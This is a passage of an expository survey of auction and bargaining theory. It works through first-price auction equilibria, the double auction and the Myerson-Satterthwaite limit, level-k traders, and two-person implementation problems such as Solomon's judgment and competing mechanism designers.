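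If one bidder's value is known, that bidder has to randomise. William Vickrey solved this case in 1961. Suppose bidder 2's value is known to be 1 and bidder 1's is uniform from 0 to 1. If bidder 2 always made the same bid below 1, bidder 1 would bid slightly more whenever that was profitable. In equilibrium, bidder 2 draws a bid between 1/2 and 3/4, and bidder 1 bids 1 − 1/(4v) if v is at least 1/2. A bid b from bidder 2 then wins with probability 1/(4(1 − b)) and gains 1 − b if it wins, so every bid in the range has an expected gain of 1/4.

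Kaplan and Zamir connect the two cases. If bidder 2's value can be anything in a narrow range just above 1, bidder 2 bids without randomising, and bids much more at the top of the range than at the bottom. As the range shrinks to a point, the distribution of these bids approaches Vickrey's mixture. Harsanyi explained mixed strategies in general the same way.

### Why a solution still needs checking

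The differential equations only ensure that no bidder gains from a *small* change in the bid. Take two bidders with values from 0 to 1 again, and suppose that both follow this rule: bid zero if v is below 1/2, and v/2 + 1/(8v) otherwise. If a bidder with value v makes the bid that belongs to another value z of at least 1/2, this bid wins with probability z, and the expected gain is

z(v − z/2 − 1/(8z)) = zv − z²/2 − 1/8.

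This is highest at z = v, so everyone with a value of at least 1/2 makes the best bid in the range from 1/2 to 5/8. Yet the pair of strategies is not an equilibrium. A bidder with value 1 bids 5/8, always wins and gains 3/8. A bid just above zero would win whenever the rival bids zero, which is half the time, and would gain almost 1/2 on average. The rule is an equilibrium only if the auction has a minimum bid of 1/2 and bidders with lower values stay out.

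Kaplan and Zamir, adapting an argument by Elmar Wolfstetter, show when a bidder cannot gain from a large change in bid. Let W(b) be the probability that a bid b wins. A bidder with value v has the expected payoff W(b)(v − b), and its derivative in b, W′(b)(v − b) − W(b), rises with v. If a bidder with a lower value makes a lower bid under the rule, the derivative at that bid is zero for that bidder and so positive for a bidder with value v. This bidder's payoff therefore rises up to the bid that the rule gives for v, and by the same reasoning it falls beyond it. The argument requires that bids increase with value and leave no gaps. In the failed example, nobody bids between 0 and 1/2, and the profitable deviation lies in that gap.

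### When an equilibrium in increasing strategies exists

For most distributions the equations have no closed-form solution, and the first question is whether an equilibrium exists. Athey (2001), in *Single Crossing Properties and the Existence of Pure Strategy Equilibria in Games*, gives a condition to check for each player separately. Suppose the other player's action never falls as their type rises. The single crossing condition requires that if some type then prefers a higher action to a lower one, every higher type does too. If this holds for both players, no single type has positive probability, and there are finitely many actions, then the game has an equilibrium in which neither player randomises and higher types never choose lower actions.

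The first-price auction with independent values meets the condition. If W(b) is the probability that a bid of b wins, raising the bid from b to b′ changes the expected payoff by v(W(b′) − W(b)) − b′W(b′) + bW(b). Only the first term depends on the bidder's value v, and it never falls as v rises. Topkis's argument applies with the bidder's own value in place of the other player's strategy, so the bids need not be complements.

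Athey's proof describes strategies by finite lists of numbers, so that Kakutani's theorem applies. With finitely many actions, a nondecreasing strategy is a step function, which can be described by the types at which the action rises. If the bids are 0, 1 and 2, for instance, two numbers are enough. The possible lists form a compact and convex set. Athey shows that the lists that are best replies also form a convex set, so a fixed point exists.

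For continuous actions, the approach is to take the limit of equilibria on finer and finer grids of actions. Ties can prevent this limit from being an equilibrium, as in price competition. Athey proves that the limit is an equilibrium if payoffs are continuous, and also in first-price auctions, where the structure of the game rules out such ties. The grids can also be used to compute equilibria when the differential equations are numerically unstable.

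Computing an equilibrium can still be hard. Shimizu (2026), in *FIXP-Completeness in Second-Price Auctions*, reports the current results by Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues for first-price auctions with private values. Finding an approximate equilibrium is PPAD-complete, which makes it as hard as finding an equilibrium of a two-player game given as a payoff table. Finding an exact equilibrium is complete for FIXP, the class of problems that ask for an exact fixed point, which may be irrational. These results cover auctions with any number of bidders, so they do not show that the two-bidder case is hard.

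### The double auction

Bargaining adds a seller with private information. In *Bargaining under Incomplete Information*, Chatterjee and Samuelson (1983) let a buyer and a seller each submit a sealed offer. If the buyer's offer p is at least the seller's ask a, they trade at a price that depends on both. Here the price is midway between them, (p + a)/2. The object is worth v to the buyer and c to the seller, and both are independent and uniform from 0 to 1. One equilibrium is

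p = 2v/3 + 1/12 and a = 2c/3 + 1/4.

To check the buyer's side, note that asks are spread evenly from 1/4 to 11/12 with density 3/2. An offer p in this range leads to trade with probability (3/2)(p − 1/4). The average ask among these trades is midway between 1/4 and p, so the average price is 3p/4 + 1/16, and the buyer's expected gain is

(3/2)(p − 1/4)(v − 3p/4 − 1/16).

The buyer's expected profit is zero at p = 1/4 and at p = 4v/3 − 1/12. The best offer is halfway between, at 2v/3 + 1/12. If v is below 1/4, any offer that could lead to trade would lose money, and the formula gives an offer below every ask.

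The seller faces offers spread evenly from 1/12 to 3/4. An ask a leads to trade with probability (3/2)(3/4 − a), and the expected gain is

(3/2)(3/4 − a)(3a/4 + 3/16 − c).

This is zero at a = 3/4 and at a = 4c/3 − 1/4, and the midpoint is 2c/3 + 1/4, so both functions are best replies.

Trade takes place when the buyer's offer, 2v/3 + 1/12, is at least the seller's ask, 2c/3 + 1/4, which requires v to exceed c by at least 1/4. A buyer with v = 0.6 and a seller with c = 0.4 could both gain from trading, but the buyer offers 0.483 and the seller asks 0.517, so the deal fails. Trade takes place in 9/32 of all meetings, although it would be worthwhile in half of them. The lost trades are the least valuable ones, so the average gain per meeting is still 9/64 (0.141), out of a possible 1/6 (0.167).

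### The most that any bargaining rules can achieve

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no set of rules has an equilibrium that recovers all the lost trades. The result assumes that nobody adds money from outside and that no type of trader expects a loss from taking part.

For uniform values the argument is short. In any equilibrium, a seller with cost c can act as a seller with a slightly higher cost would. This leads to the same sales, and each sale is worth more to the seller with the lower cost. As costs fall, the seller's expected gain must therefore rise at a rate equal to the probability of selling. A sale by a seller with cost c thus adds to the gains of all sellers with lower costs, who are a share c of all sellers. Averaged over all meetings, the sellers' gain is at least the average of c, counting only meetings that lead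 to trade. In the same way, the buyers' gain is at least the average of 1 − v over the same meetings. These gains have to come out of v − c, the total that each trade creates. On average over the trades that occur,

v − c ≥ c + (1 − v), which means v − c ≥ 1/2.

If every worthwhile trade took place, the average of v − c over trades would be 1/3. Some trades must therefore be excluded, and excluding those with the smallest v − c loses the least gain. If trade occurs only when v − c is at least t, the average over trades is (1 + 2t)/3, which reaches the required 1/2 at t = 1/4. The double auction's equilibrium has the same trading rule, so its average gain of 9/64 is the highest possible.

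An outsider could make every worthwhile trade happen by subsidizing the traders, but the subsidy would have to average at least 1/6 per meeting, which is the average gain from trade.

The impossibility holds for any two distributions with positive density on overlapping intervals, but it can fail without those densities. Myerson and Satterthwaite give an example in which the seller's cost is 1 or 4 and the buyer's value is 0 or 3, each with probability one half, and a fixed price of 2 produces every worthwhile trade. The result also assumes that a dollar is worth the same to a trader however much they gain or lose. Garratt and Pycia show in *Efficient Bilateral Trade* that efficient trade becomes possible if traders are risk-averse enough or if their wealth affects their choices strongly enough.

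The double auction can reach the limit when values are uniform, but Crawford cites a result by Mark Satterthwaite and Steven Williams that for almost all other distributions, every equilibrium falls short of what the best rules could achieve.

### A continuum of equilibria

The double auction also has an equilibrium for each price q between 0 and 1, in which the buyer offers q if v is at least q and 0 otherwise, and the seller asks q if c is at most q and 1 otherwise. The buyer then faces an ask of either q or 1. An offer below q buys nothing, an offer between q and 1 buys from the same sellers as q at a higher price, and an offer of 1 adds only purchases at a price of 1. A buyer with v above q therefore does best to offer q, and one with v below q does best to offer 0. The same reasoning applies to the seller. Neither argument depends on the distributions of v and c, so these strategies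 are an equilibrium for any distributions.

In such an equilibrium, the traders behave as if someone had posted the price q, and the average gain is q(1 − q)/2. This is 0.125 at q = 1/2, 0.045 at q = 0.1, and close to zero when q is close to 0 or 1.

Traders can also use several prices. With the prices 1/3 and 2/3, buyers with values between 1/3 and 0.76 offer 1/3, and those with higher values offer 2/3. Sellers with costs below 0.24 ask 1/3, and those with costs between 0.24 and 2/3 ask 2/3. Everyone else stays out. A buyer with v = 0.76 expects to gain 0.102 from either offer. The average gain is 0.131, which is between the average gains from the best single price and the linear equilibrium.

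Leininger, Linhart and Radner (1989), in *Equilibria of the Sealed-Bid Mechanism for Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, describe two uncountable families of equilibria, one with smooth strategies and one with step functions. These equilibria range in efficiency from the best possible down to zero. They found this discouraging for using the double auction in practice, unless bargainers turn out to play linear strategies.

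The rules and the distributions of values therefore do not determine how much trade takes place. Saying that a double auction achieves 9/64 assumes that the traders will coordinate on the linear equilibrium, and that assumption needs its own support, such as evidence on behaviour. Comparisons between rules also depend on which equilibrium the traders play. A price of 1/2 that somebody actually posts yields 1/8 for certain, which is less than the double auction's best equilibrium but more than many of its others. Myerson and Satterthwaite's upper limit applies to all equilibria, so an analyst can use it without knowing which one the traders will play.

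### Computing equilibria by repeated replies

Reeves and Wellman start from a simple strategy, such as offering one's true value, and repeatedly compute the best reply until it stops changing. They cover two-player games in which payoffs are linear in types and actions, though the linear formula may depend on how the two actions compare. If types are distributed uniformly or piecewise uniformly, the best reply to a piecewise linear strategy is also piecewise linear. A computer can therefore store each strategy exactly as a list of slopes, intercepts and breakpoints.

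In the first-price auction with values from 0 to 1, one step is enough. Against a rival who bids their full value, a bid b wins with probability b and earns b(v − b), so the best reply is v/2. In the double auction, the procedure takes several steps to come within 0.001 of the linear equilibrium. One can follow them by hand. If L is the lowest ask, the buyer's best reply is 2v/3 + L/3, and if H is the highest offer, the seller's best reply is 2c/3 + H/3. Starting from honest offers and revising both at once gives:

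| Step | Buyer offers | Seller asks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | v | c |
| 1 | 2v/3 | 2c/3 + 1/3 |
| 2 | 2v/3 + 1/9 | 2c/3 + 2/9 |
| 3 | 2v/3 + 2/27 | 2c/3 + 7/27 |
| Limit | 2v/3 + 1/12 | 2c/3 + 1/4 |

From step 1 onwards, each step divides the distance from the limit by three. But the equilibrium reached depends on the starting point. If the traders begin with the strategies for a single price q, the procedure stops there, because these strategies are already best replies to each other.

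Reeves and Wellman encountered this in a similar game, in which two producers in a supply chain each ask for part of a known sum and get what they ask if the sum covers both requests. They started both producers from the same strategy, and the best replies eventually alternated between two strategies. Each was a best reply to the other, so the two formed an equilibrium, in which the producers ask for fixed shares of the sum. Their program did not find a symmetric equilibrium in which asks rise with costs. They derived that equilibrium by hand, and the program confirmed it by finding that the strategy is a best reply to itself.

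Replacing a continuous game with a coarse grid can add equilibria that the original game does not have. In the first-price auction, bidding half one's value is the only equilibrium. If bidders must instead choose a fraction of their value in steps of 0.05, it is also an equilibrium for both to bid 0.45 times their value. Raising the fraction to 0.50 would lower a bidder's average gain from 0.1833 to 0.1825, and no fraction in between is available.

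### Traders who misjudge each other

In equilibrium, each trader is right about how the other's offers depend on the other's value. *Efficient Mechanisms for Level-k Bilateral Trading* (Crawford, 2015) replaces this assumption with a model that, in many experiments, better fits people's first attempts at a game. A level-1 trader believes the other's offer is equally likely to be any amount from 0 to 1. A level-2 trader believes the other is a level-1 trader and chooses a best reply to that. Estimates from experiments put most people at level 1 or 2.

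A random offer has the same distribution as an honest offer from a trader whose value is uniform. The level-1 strategies are therefore step 1 of the table above, and the level-2 strategies are step 2. The outcomes differ widely:

| Traders | Trade when v − c is at least | Probability of trade | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both level 2 | 1/6 | 0.347 | 0.154 |
| Linear equilibrium | 1/4 | 0.281 | 0.141 |
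| One of each level | 1/3 | 0.222 | 0.123 |
| Both level 1 | 1/2 | 0.125 | 0.083 |

Crawford's text gives the average gain for two level-1 traders as 1/24, but the gain is 1/12 if they trade whenever the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost by at least 1/2. Level-1 buyers offer too little because they expect lower asks than sellers really make, and level-1 sellers ask too much because they expect higher offers than buyers really make. Level-2 traders overestimate how tough the other side will be and concede more than they would in equilibrium.

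Two level-2 traders gain more than Myerson and Satterthwaite's limit of 9/64, which is possible because the limit applies only to traders with correct beliefs. With two level-1 traders, small individual errors together greatly reduce the total gains. A level-1 buyer bids 2v/3, while the best reply to a level-1 seller is 2v/3 + 1/9, and switching to it would add at most 1/72, or about 0.014, to the buyer's expected gain. The seller could likewise add at most 1/72 by switching to a best reply. The pair is an approximate equilibrium with a tolerance of 0.014, yet it loses about 40% of the gains that the linear equilibrium achieves.

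Crawford then asks which rules suit such traders, considering only rules under which both sides report their values and honesty is each trader's best reply given their beliefs. With uniform values, the rules that reproduce the linear equilibrium's trades and prices remain the best of this kind at every level. If everyone reports honestly, reports are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so the level-1 belief is correct, as is the level-2 belief that builds on it. With other distributions and unknown levels, the best rule is generally a posted price, because traders can accept or refuse a fixed price without any belief about the other side. In *Mechanism Design with Level-k Types*, Terri Kneeland considers a wider set of rules and finds that some achieve every worthwhile trade.

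Evidence on how people play the double auction is limited. *The Sealed Bid Mechanism* reports eight experiments in which subjects captured a large part of the possible gains and behaved broadly as in the linear equilibrium. These results count against the posted-price equilibria, in which offers do not rise smoothly with value. They do not distinguish the linear equilibrium from Crawford's model, because level-1, level-2 and equilibrium traders all raise their offers by two thirds of any increase in value. Level-1 offers differ from equilibrium offers by a constant 1/12 and level-2 offers by a constant 1/36, so a test would have to measure precisely how high offers are.

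## Designing rules for two people

The double auction has an equilibrium with the highest possible gains from trade, but it also has equilibria in which almost nobody trades. To rule out bad equilibria like these, someone designing a game starts from the outcomes she wants and looks for rules whose equilibria lead to those outcomes and no others.

Maskin and Sjostrom describe the standard version of this problem in *Implementation Theory* (2002). The players' preferences over outcomes depend on the state of the world, which the players know and the designer does not. Her goal specifies the outcomes she wants in each state. She chooses a mechanism, which consists of a set of messages for each player and an outcome for each pair of messages. The players then send messages simultaneously. The mechanism implements the goal if, in every state, its equilibria produce all the outcomes she wants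 and no others.

### Attainable sets

A player's attainable set contains the outcomes that the player can bring about by changing message while the other's message stays fixed. Take this mechanism with outcomes a, b and c:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| T | a | b |
| B | c | a |

If player 2 sends L, player 1 can reach a by sending T and c by sending B, so player 1's attainable set is {a, c}. If player 1 sends T, player 2's attainable set is {a, b}. The pair (T, L) is an equilibrium exactly when player 1 likes a at least as much as c and player 2 likes a at least as much as b. In general, a pair of messages is an equilibrium if and only if its outcome is best for each player within that player's attainable set.

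This form of the mutual best-reply condition suits a designer because she controls the attainable sets, while the state determines how the players rank the outcomes in them.

### Honesty as one equilibrium among several

When players have private types, as in an auction, there are infinitely many possible mechanisms. The revelation principle narrows the search. For any equilibrium of any mechanism, there is another mechanism in which the players only report their types, reporting truthfully is an equilibrium, and the outcomes are the same.

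In the first-price auction with values from 0 to 1, for example, both bidders bid half their value. The designer could instead ask the bidders to report their values, give the object to the bidder with the higher report and charge half of that report. A bidder with value v who reports z wins with probability z and expects to gain z(v − z/2), which is highest at z = v. The same reasoning covers every mechanism, because a false report only produces the message that some other type would have sent, and the player could already have sent that message in the original mechanism.

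But the new mechanism may have other equilibria. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) notes that this can happen even when honesty is a best reply to every possible report. In a second-price auction, the higher bidder wins and pays the other's bid, and no bidder ever gains by misstating their value. Yet if the bidders' values are 0.8 and 0.5, it is also an equilibrium for the first to bid 0 and the second to bid 1. The second bidder gets the object for free, and the first would have to pay 1 to win it, more than the object is worth to them.

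Whitmeyer (2026), in *Principal Revelations of the Revelation Principle*, considers designers who judge a mechanism by all the payoffs its equilibria could give them. The value they assign to the mechanism must lie between the worst and best of these payoffs and vary continuously with them. Whitmeyer proves that, under these conditions, the revelation principle holds in every environment only for a designer who assumes the players will choose her favourite equilibrium.

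The argument starts from a reporting game. Two agents each have type 0 or 1 with equal probability and report it. Each gets 0 if both tell the truth or both lie, and −1 if only one lies. With numbers that fit Whitmeyer's construction, the designer gets 10 if both tell the truth, 6 if both lie and 4 if only one does. Honesty by both is an equilibrium, and so is lying by both. In the remaining equilibria each agent lies half the time, which gives the designer 10/4 + 6/4 + 4/2 = 6. Now add a message C, with payoffs such as these:

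| | Truth | Lie | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0, 0 | −1, −1 | 1, −½ |
| Lie | −1, −1 | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| C | −½, 1 | 1, −1 | 0, 0 |

Choosing C earns each agent more than lying, whatever the other does, so neither agent lies. Once lying is ruled out, telling the truth earns each agent more than C, whatever the other does. Honesty is therefore the only equilibrium, and the designer is guaranteed 10.

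No mechanism with only two reports per agent can match this. To earn 10 for certain, the designer needs the outcome to match the agents' types in all four cases, so each agent's two types must send different reports. All four pairs of reports are then in use, so none can lead to an outcome involving C. The mechanism is therefore the original reporting game, with its bad equilibria. The revelation principle is safer for proving upper limits, such as Myerson and Satterthwaite's limit on the gains from trade.

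Payments can also remove bad equilibria. Whitmeyer shows this for settings where types are independent, each agent cares only about their own type, the outcome and money, and the designer can set any payments. Some reporting mechanism then has honesty as its only equilibrium and gives the designer nearly the payoff she was aiming for. With two equally likely types per agent, the extra payments turn the reports into a high-stakes game of matching pennies. These payments average zero for an agent whose counterpart is honest, so honesty remains an equilibrium. In any equilibrium, they also force each agent to use both reports about equally often, as honest agents would, and an agent facing such reports does best to tell the truth.

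Iakovlev (2026), in *Adversarial Elicitation*, studies a game between an informed player and a decision maker, and judges a mechanism by its worst equilibrium. The informed player wants the highest possible action whatever the facts. If the decision maker commits fully to a response to each message, the informed player either prefers the same message whatever the facts or is indifferent and may ignore them. The decision maker is then guaranteed no more than she could get without communication.

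Partial commitment does better. Suppose the state is low or high, actions run from 0 to 1, and the decision maker commits to action 0 after message l and 1 after message h. This commitment binds her only half the time, and otherwise she chooses freely, doing what seems best given the message. If the informed player uses both messages, they must be equally attractive, so her free response to l must exceed her free response to h by 1. That is possible only if the informed player always sends l when the state is high and h when it is low, which fully reveals the state. Iakovlev excludes by assumption the equilibria in which only one message is ever sent.

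### Monotonicity and Solomon's judgment

Suppose both players know the state, and a mechanism that implements the goal reaches a wanted outcome a through an equilibrium in state θ. Each player then ranks a at least as high as everything in their attainable set. Now suppose the state changes to θ′ and, for each player, a still ranks at least as high as every outcome it matched or beat in θ. The attainable sets are the same as before, so the same messages are still an equilibrium and still lead to a. Because the mechanism implements the goal, a must be wanted in θ′ too. A goal is called monotonic if a wanted outcome stays wanted after any such change in the state, and Eric Maskin proved in 1977 that every goal a mechanism can implement is monotonic.

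If a meets the goal in state θ but not in θ′, there must therefore be a player who ranks some outcome b no higher than a in θ but prefers b to a in θ′. *Correlated equilibrium implementation* (2025) calls this player a whistle-blower. The designer can put b in the whistle-blower's attainable set. The whistle-blower then has no reason to switch from a to b in θ but does in θ′, so the equilibrium that produces a in θ is no longer an equilibrium in θ′.

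In the Bible, two women claim the same child, and King Solomon proposes to cut it in two. One begs him to give it to the other woman, who tells him to go ahead and cut. *Programming and Verifying Subgame Perfect Mechanisms* calls the women Anne and Bess and uses three outcomes. Their words suggest these preferences, from best to worst:

| | Anne's order | Bess's order | Solomon's goal |
|---|---|---|---|
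| Anne is the mother | Anne gets the child, Bess gets it, cut | Bess gets the child, cut, Anne gets it | Anne gets the child |
| Bess is the mother | Anne gets the child, cut, Bess gets it | Bess gets the child, Anne gets it, cut | Bess gets the child |

Suppose a mechanism has an equilibrium that gives the child to Anne when she is the mother. Bess ranks this outcome last, so it must be the only one in her attainable set, or she would change her message. If Bess is the mother and both women send the same messages as before, Bess still cannot change the outcome and Anne still gets her first choice, so the messages are again an equilibrium and the child goes to the wrong woman.

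No mechanism can avoid this, because there is no whistle-blower. Anne always ranks having the child first. Bess ranks Anne getting the child above cutting him in two if she is the mother, but below it if she is an impostor. Solomon's method worked only because the false claimant did not see through it. If she too had begged him to spare the child, he would have learned nothing.

Money can help settle a dispute over an object such as a painting. *The second-price auction solves King Solomon's dilemma* (2011) assumes that the object is worth more to the true owner than to the impostor by at least a known margin. An entry fee below this margin is then enough to settle the dispute. If only one person claims the object, she gets it free. If both do, each pays the fee and they hold a second-price auction. With honest bids, the owner wins and makes a profit even after the fee, so she always claims.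 The impostor would lose and still pay the fee, so she doesn't claim, and nobody pays anything.

This reasoning assumes that bids are honest. In another Nash equilibrium, the impostor claims and plans to bid an absurd amount, so the owner does best to withdraw. To rule this out, we have to assume that nobody plans a bid that can do worse than an honest one but never better.

### Why two people are the hard case

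Monotonicity is necessary for any number of players, and with three or more it is nearly sufficient. In Maskin's mechanism for this case, each player reports the state and an outcome the designer wants in that state. If they all agree, that outcome happens. If exactly one player disagrees, the designer knows who it is. She grants the dissenter's request only if, according to the others' report, the dissenter would not prefer it to the agreed outcome. A dissenter can therefore gain only when the others are lying. If there is more disagreement, a contest of announced numbers decides who dictates the outcome, and almost always someone would want to change their number.

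With two players, disagreement shows that somebody has deviated but not who. Let (m1, m2) be an equilibrium in state θ with outcome a, and (m1′, m2′) an equilibrium in state θ′ with outcome a′. Suppose the designer receives m1 and m2′. Either the state is θ′ and player 1 has deviated, or the state is θ and player 2 has. The outcome d of this pair has to deter both:

- In θ′, player 1 must not prefer d to a′, or player 1 would send m1 instead of m1′.
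- In θ, player 2 must not prefer d to a, or player 2 would send m2′ instead of m2.

Solomon's goal also fails this test. For honesty to be an equilibrium, the outcome when both women claim to be the mother must meet two conditions. If Anne is the impostor, it must be no better for her than Bess getting the child, and if Bess is the impostor, it must be no better for her than Anne getting the child. Each of these is the impostor's worst outcome, so no single outcome meets both conditions. Solomon therefore cannot make honesty an equilibrium, even if he allows other equilibria.

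Suppose next that a contract should split 100 between two partners as 60 and 40 in one state and as 40 and 60 in the other. If partner 1 reports the first state and partner 2 the second, neither may get more than 40, or one of them could gain by lying. The contract therefore has to destroy 20. Even then, honesty is only one of several equilibria, because both partners want more money in either state. Maskin and Sjostrom warn that players may renegotiate wasteful outcomes. If the partners agree to share the last 20, one of them gets more than 40 and honesty is no longer a mutual best reply. Once every outcome divides the full 100, the game is in effect zero-sum, so every equilibrium gives the same split, regardless of the state.

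An outcome that deters both players can itself be an equilibrium. *Rational Bargaining* (2026) considers rules for dividing a dollar that have one equilibrium in which player 1 gets everything and another in which player 2 does. If player 1 uses the strategy from the first equilibrium and player 2 uses the strategy from the second, each prevents the other from getting anything, so both get nothing and neither can do better by changing strategy alone. In the game of naming shares, this is the equilibrium (1, 1), in which both demand the whole dollar. Any rules that keep both extreme divisions as equilibria also have an equilibrium in which both players get nothing.

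Many economic problems have a good deterrent because both players can be left with nothing. Maskin and Sjostrom describe a mechanism for two people dividing a stock of goods. Each announces a division and a state. If the announcements match and the division is wanted in that state, it takes effect. If they agree about player 2's preferences but not player 1's, player 1 receives the bundle she requests and player 2 gets nothing, provided that player 1 would not prefer that bundle to her share of player 2's announced division if player 2's report about her were true. The same rule applies with the players' roles reversed. After any other disagreement, both get nothing. Player 1 can therefore expose a false report about her tastes but cannot gain by disputing a true one. The mechanism implements every monotonic goal that always gives both people something.

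If the players might rank the outcomes in any order, the prospects are much worse. Leonid Hurwicz and David Schmeidler proved in 1978 that any goal that is efficient and that some two-person mechanism implements is then dictatorial, meaning that it always selects the same player's favourite. Efficient here means that the goal never selects an outcome when both players prefer another. Maskin and Sjostrom's proof uses attainable sets:

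1. For every outcome a, one of the players can always reach it, whatever message the other sends. Otherwise, player 2 has a message that puts a out of player 1's reach, and player 1 has one that puts a out of player 2's reach. Let x be the outcome when they send these messages. If both rank a first and x second, neither can improve on x, so x is an equilibrium outcome although both prefer a.
2. The same player can always reach every outcome. If player 1 could always reach a and player 2 could always reach b, there would be no equilibrium when player 1 ranks a first and player 2 ranks b first. At least one of them would always want to switch.

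This problem disappears with three people. *The Paradox of Strategic Altruism* (Savva, Lombardi and Jain, 2026) describes Maskin's king-maker mechanism, in which one person names one of the others, who then chooses the outcome. The mechanism is efficient and has no dictator. With only two people, the first can name only the second, who would then be a dictator.

Savva and colleagues study players who each choose what is best for the others instead of themselves. With two such players, swapping the two players' message sets turns the game into one between selfish players, so exactly the same goals are possible as with selfish players.

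Moore and Repullo (1990), in *Nash Implementation*, found a condition that is both necessary and sufficient for two players, and Dutta and Sen (1991), in *A Necessary and Sufficient Condition for Two-Person Nash Implementation*, found an equivalent one. In Moore and Repullo's version, the designer must find a range of possible outcomes and, for each wanted outcome in each state, an attainable set for each player in which that outcome is the player's favourite. Four requirements must then hold in every state:

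- If a wanted outcome from some state is still both players' favourite in the sets chosen for it, it is wanted here too.
- If an outcome is one player's favourite in such a set and the other player's favourite in the whole range, it is wanted.
- If an outcome is both players' favourite in the whole range, it is wanted.
- Any set for player 1 and any set for player 2 have a chosen outcome in common. If it is both players' favourite in these two sets, it is wanted.

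Only the last requirement is special to two players. Solomon's goal violates its first half because the sets have no outcome in common, and the dollar example violates its second half. Dutta and Sen also used their condition to find restrictions on preferences that allow efficient goals without a dictator.

Another approach is to have the players move in turn and count only subgame-perfect equilibria. Echenique and Núñez (2026), in *Compromise by "Multimatum"*, do this for two people who must choose a common policy. Player 1 offers a set of policies. Player 2 either picks one or rejects the set and offers another that is at least as large, from which player 1 must pick. Suppose policies are numbers from 0 to 1, and player 1 wants a low number and player 2 a high one. If player 1 offers the policies from 0 to 0.3, player 2 rejects them and offers those from 0.7 to 1, and player 1 picks 0.7.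 If player 1 offers 0 to 0.6, player 2 picks 0.6. Player 1's best offer is 0 to 0.5, from which player 2 picks 0.5.

Echenique and Núñez score a policy for each player by the share of all policies that the player likes no better than that policy. Under mild conditions, the equilibrium outcomes of their game are exactly the policies that maximize the lower of the two players' scores.

### Two designers at once

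Designers may also compete with each other, as when two sellers each design an auction for the same buyers. Han (2021), in *Robust Equilibria in General Competing Mechanism Games*, explains that the revelation principle then fails because buyers know what the other seller offers as well as their own types. A seller may want to respond to the other's offer, so each mechanism can depend on the other, which depends on the first, and so on. Han's solution uses at least three agents, so that a majority can report which designer has deviated.

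Roger Myerson showed in 1982 that two designers may have no equilibrium even if each deals only with their own agent. Roberson (2026), in *Interacting Principal-Agent Games*, works through his example. Two teams each consist of a principal and a member, whose type is A or B with equal probability. The member reports a type, and the principal's mechanism turns the report into an action, A, B or C, possibly at random. These are the payoffs:

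| Action | Principal | Member |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the member's type | 6 | 1 |
| C | 5 | 0 |
| Does not match | 0 | 1 or 2 |

In team 1, a mismatch gives the member a payoff of 2 if the other team's action is A or B, and 1 if it is C. In team 2, these payoffs are reversed. Each principal may use only incentive-compatible mechanisms, under which honesty is a best reply for the member.

Each principal would like to sort, which means choosing A after report A and B after report B. Under sorting, an honest member gets 1 and a lying member gets the mismatch payoff. Sorting is therefore incentive-compatible only if the mismatch payoff is certain to be 1. If it is higher on average, honesty requires mismatches to be at least as likely overall as matches. A match earns the principal only 1 more than C, and a mismatch loses 5, so the best reply is always to choose C. The principals' best replies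 then go round in a circle:

- If principal 2 always chooses C, principal 1 sorts.
- If principal 1 sorts, principal 2 sorts.
- If principal 2 sorts, principal 1 always chooses C.
- If principal 1 always chooses C, principal 2 always chooses C.

Each principal's best reply is always one of these two plans, even against a mechanism that randomises. An equilibrium would therefore have to be one of the four pairs of these plans, but in each pair one principal would switch, so there is no equilibrium.

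The cause is an abrupt change in what a principal may do. If principal 2 always chooses C, principal 1 may sort. If principal 2 instead chooses A or B with a probability of just 0.001, a member of team 1 who lies gains 0.001 on average, and sorting is no longer allowed. Debreu's existence theorem for games in which one player's choices limit the other's does not apply here, because it requires those limits to vary continuously.

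Roberson's remedy is to allow any mechanism in which the member's expected gain from the best lie, averaged over types, is at most ε. Suppose that after each report, principals 1 and 2 choose the matching action with probabilities x1 and x2, and otherwise choose C. Member 1 then gains x1x2 by lying, and member 2 gains (1 − x1)x2. Each principal raises the probability of a match until the gain reaches ε, so x1 = 1/2 and x2 = 2ε. With ε = 0.05, principal 1 matches half the time and earns 5.5, while principal 2 matches a tenth of the time and earns 5.1. Roberson shows that neither principal can earn more with another allowed mechanism, and that such equilibria exist for every positive ε in a broad class of games between principals.

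However, they do not approximate an exact equilibrium, because as ε shrinks, the pair approaches x1 = 1/2 and x2 = 0, where principal 1 could earn 6 by switching to sorting. The remedy makes sense only if members would not lie for a gain below ε. Myerson's remedy instead keeps the members strictly honest and lets a principal pass up a profitable change that a tiny shift by the other principal would rule out. Always choosing C is then stable for both principals.

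Myerson's negative result also depends on the kind of optimism that Whitmeyer describes, in which the members respond to a principal's change of mechanism by playing the equilibrium that principal likes best. Roberson reports that Attar, Campioni and Piaser found in 2023 that an equilibrium exists once this assumption is dropped.

An exact equilibrium can also exist without any of these changes. Roberson proves this for contests between principals with one member each, where a team's share of the prize rises with its output at a diminishing rate. Each principal must also be able to profit by requiring the same output from every type, whatever the other team does. This requirement doesn't depend on honest reports, and it leaves enough slack that a small change in one principal's mechanism never abruptly rules out what the other was doing.
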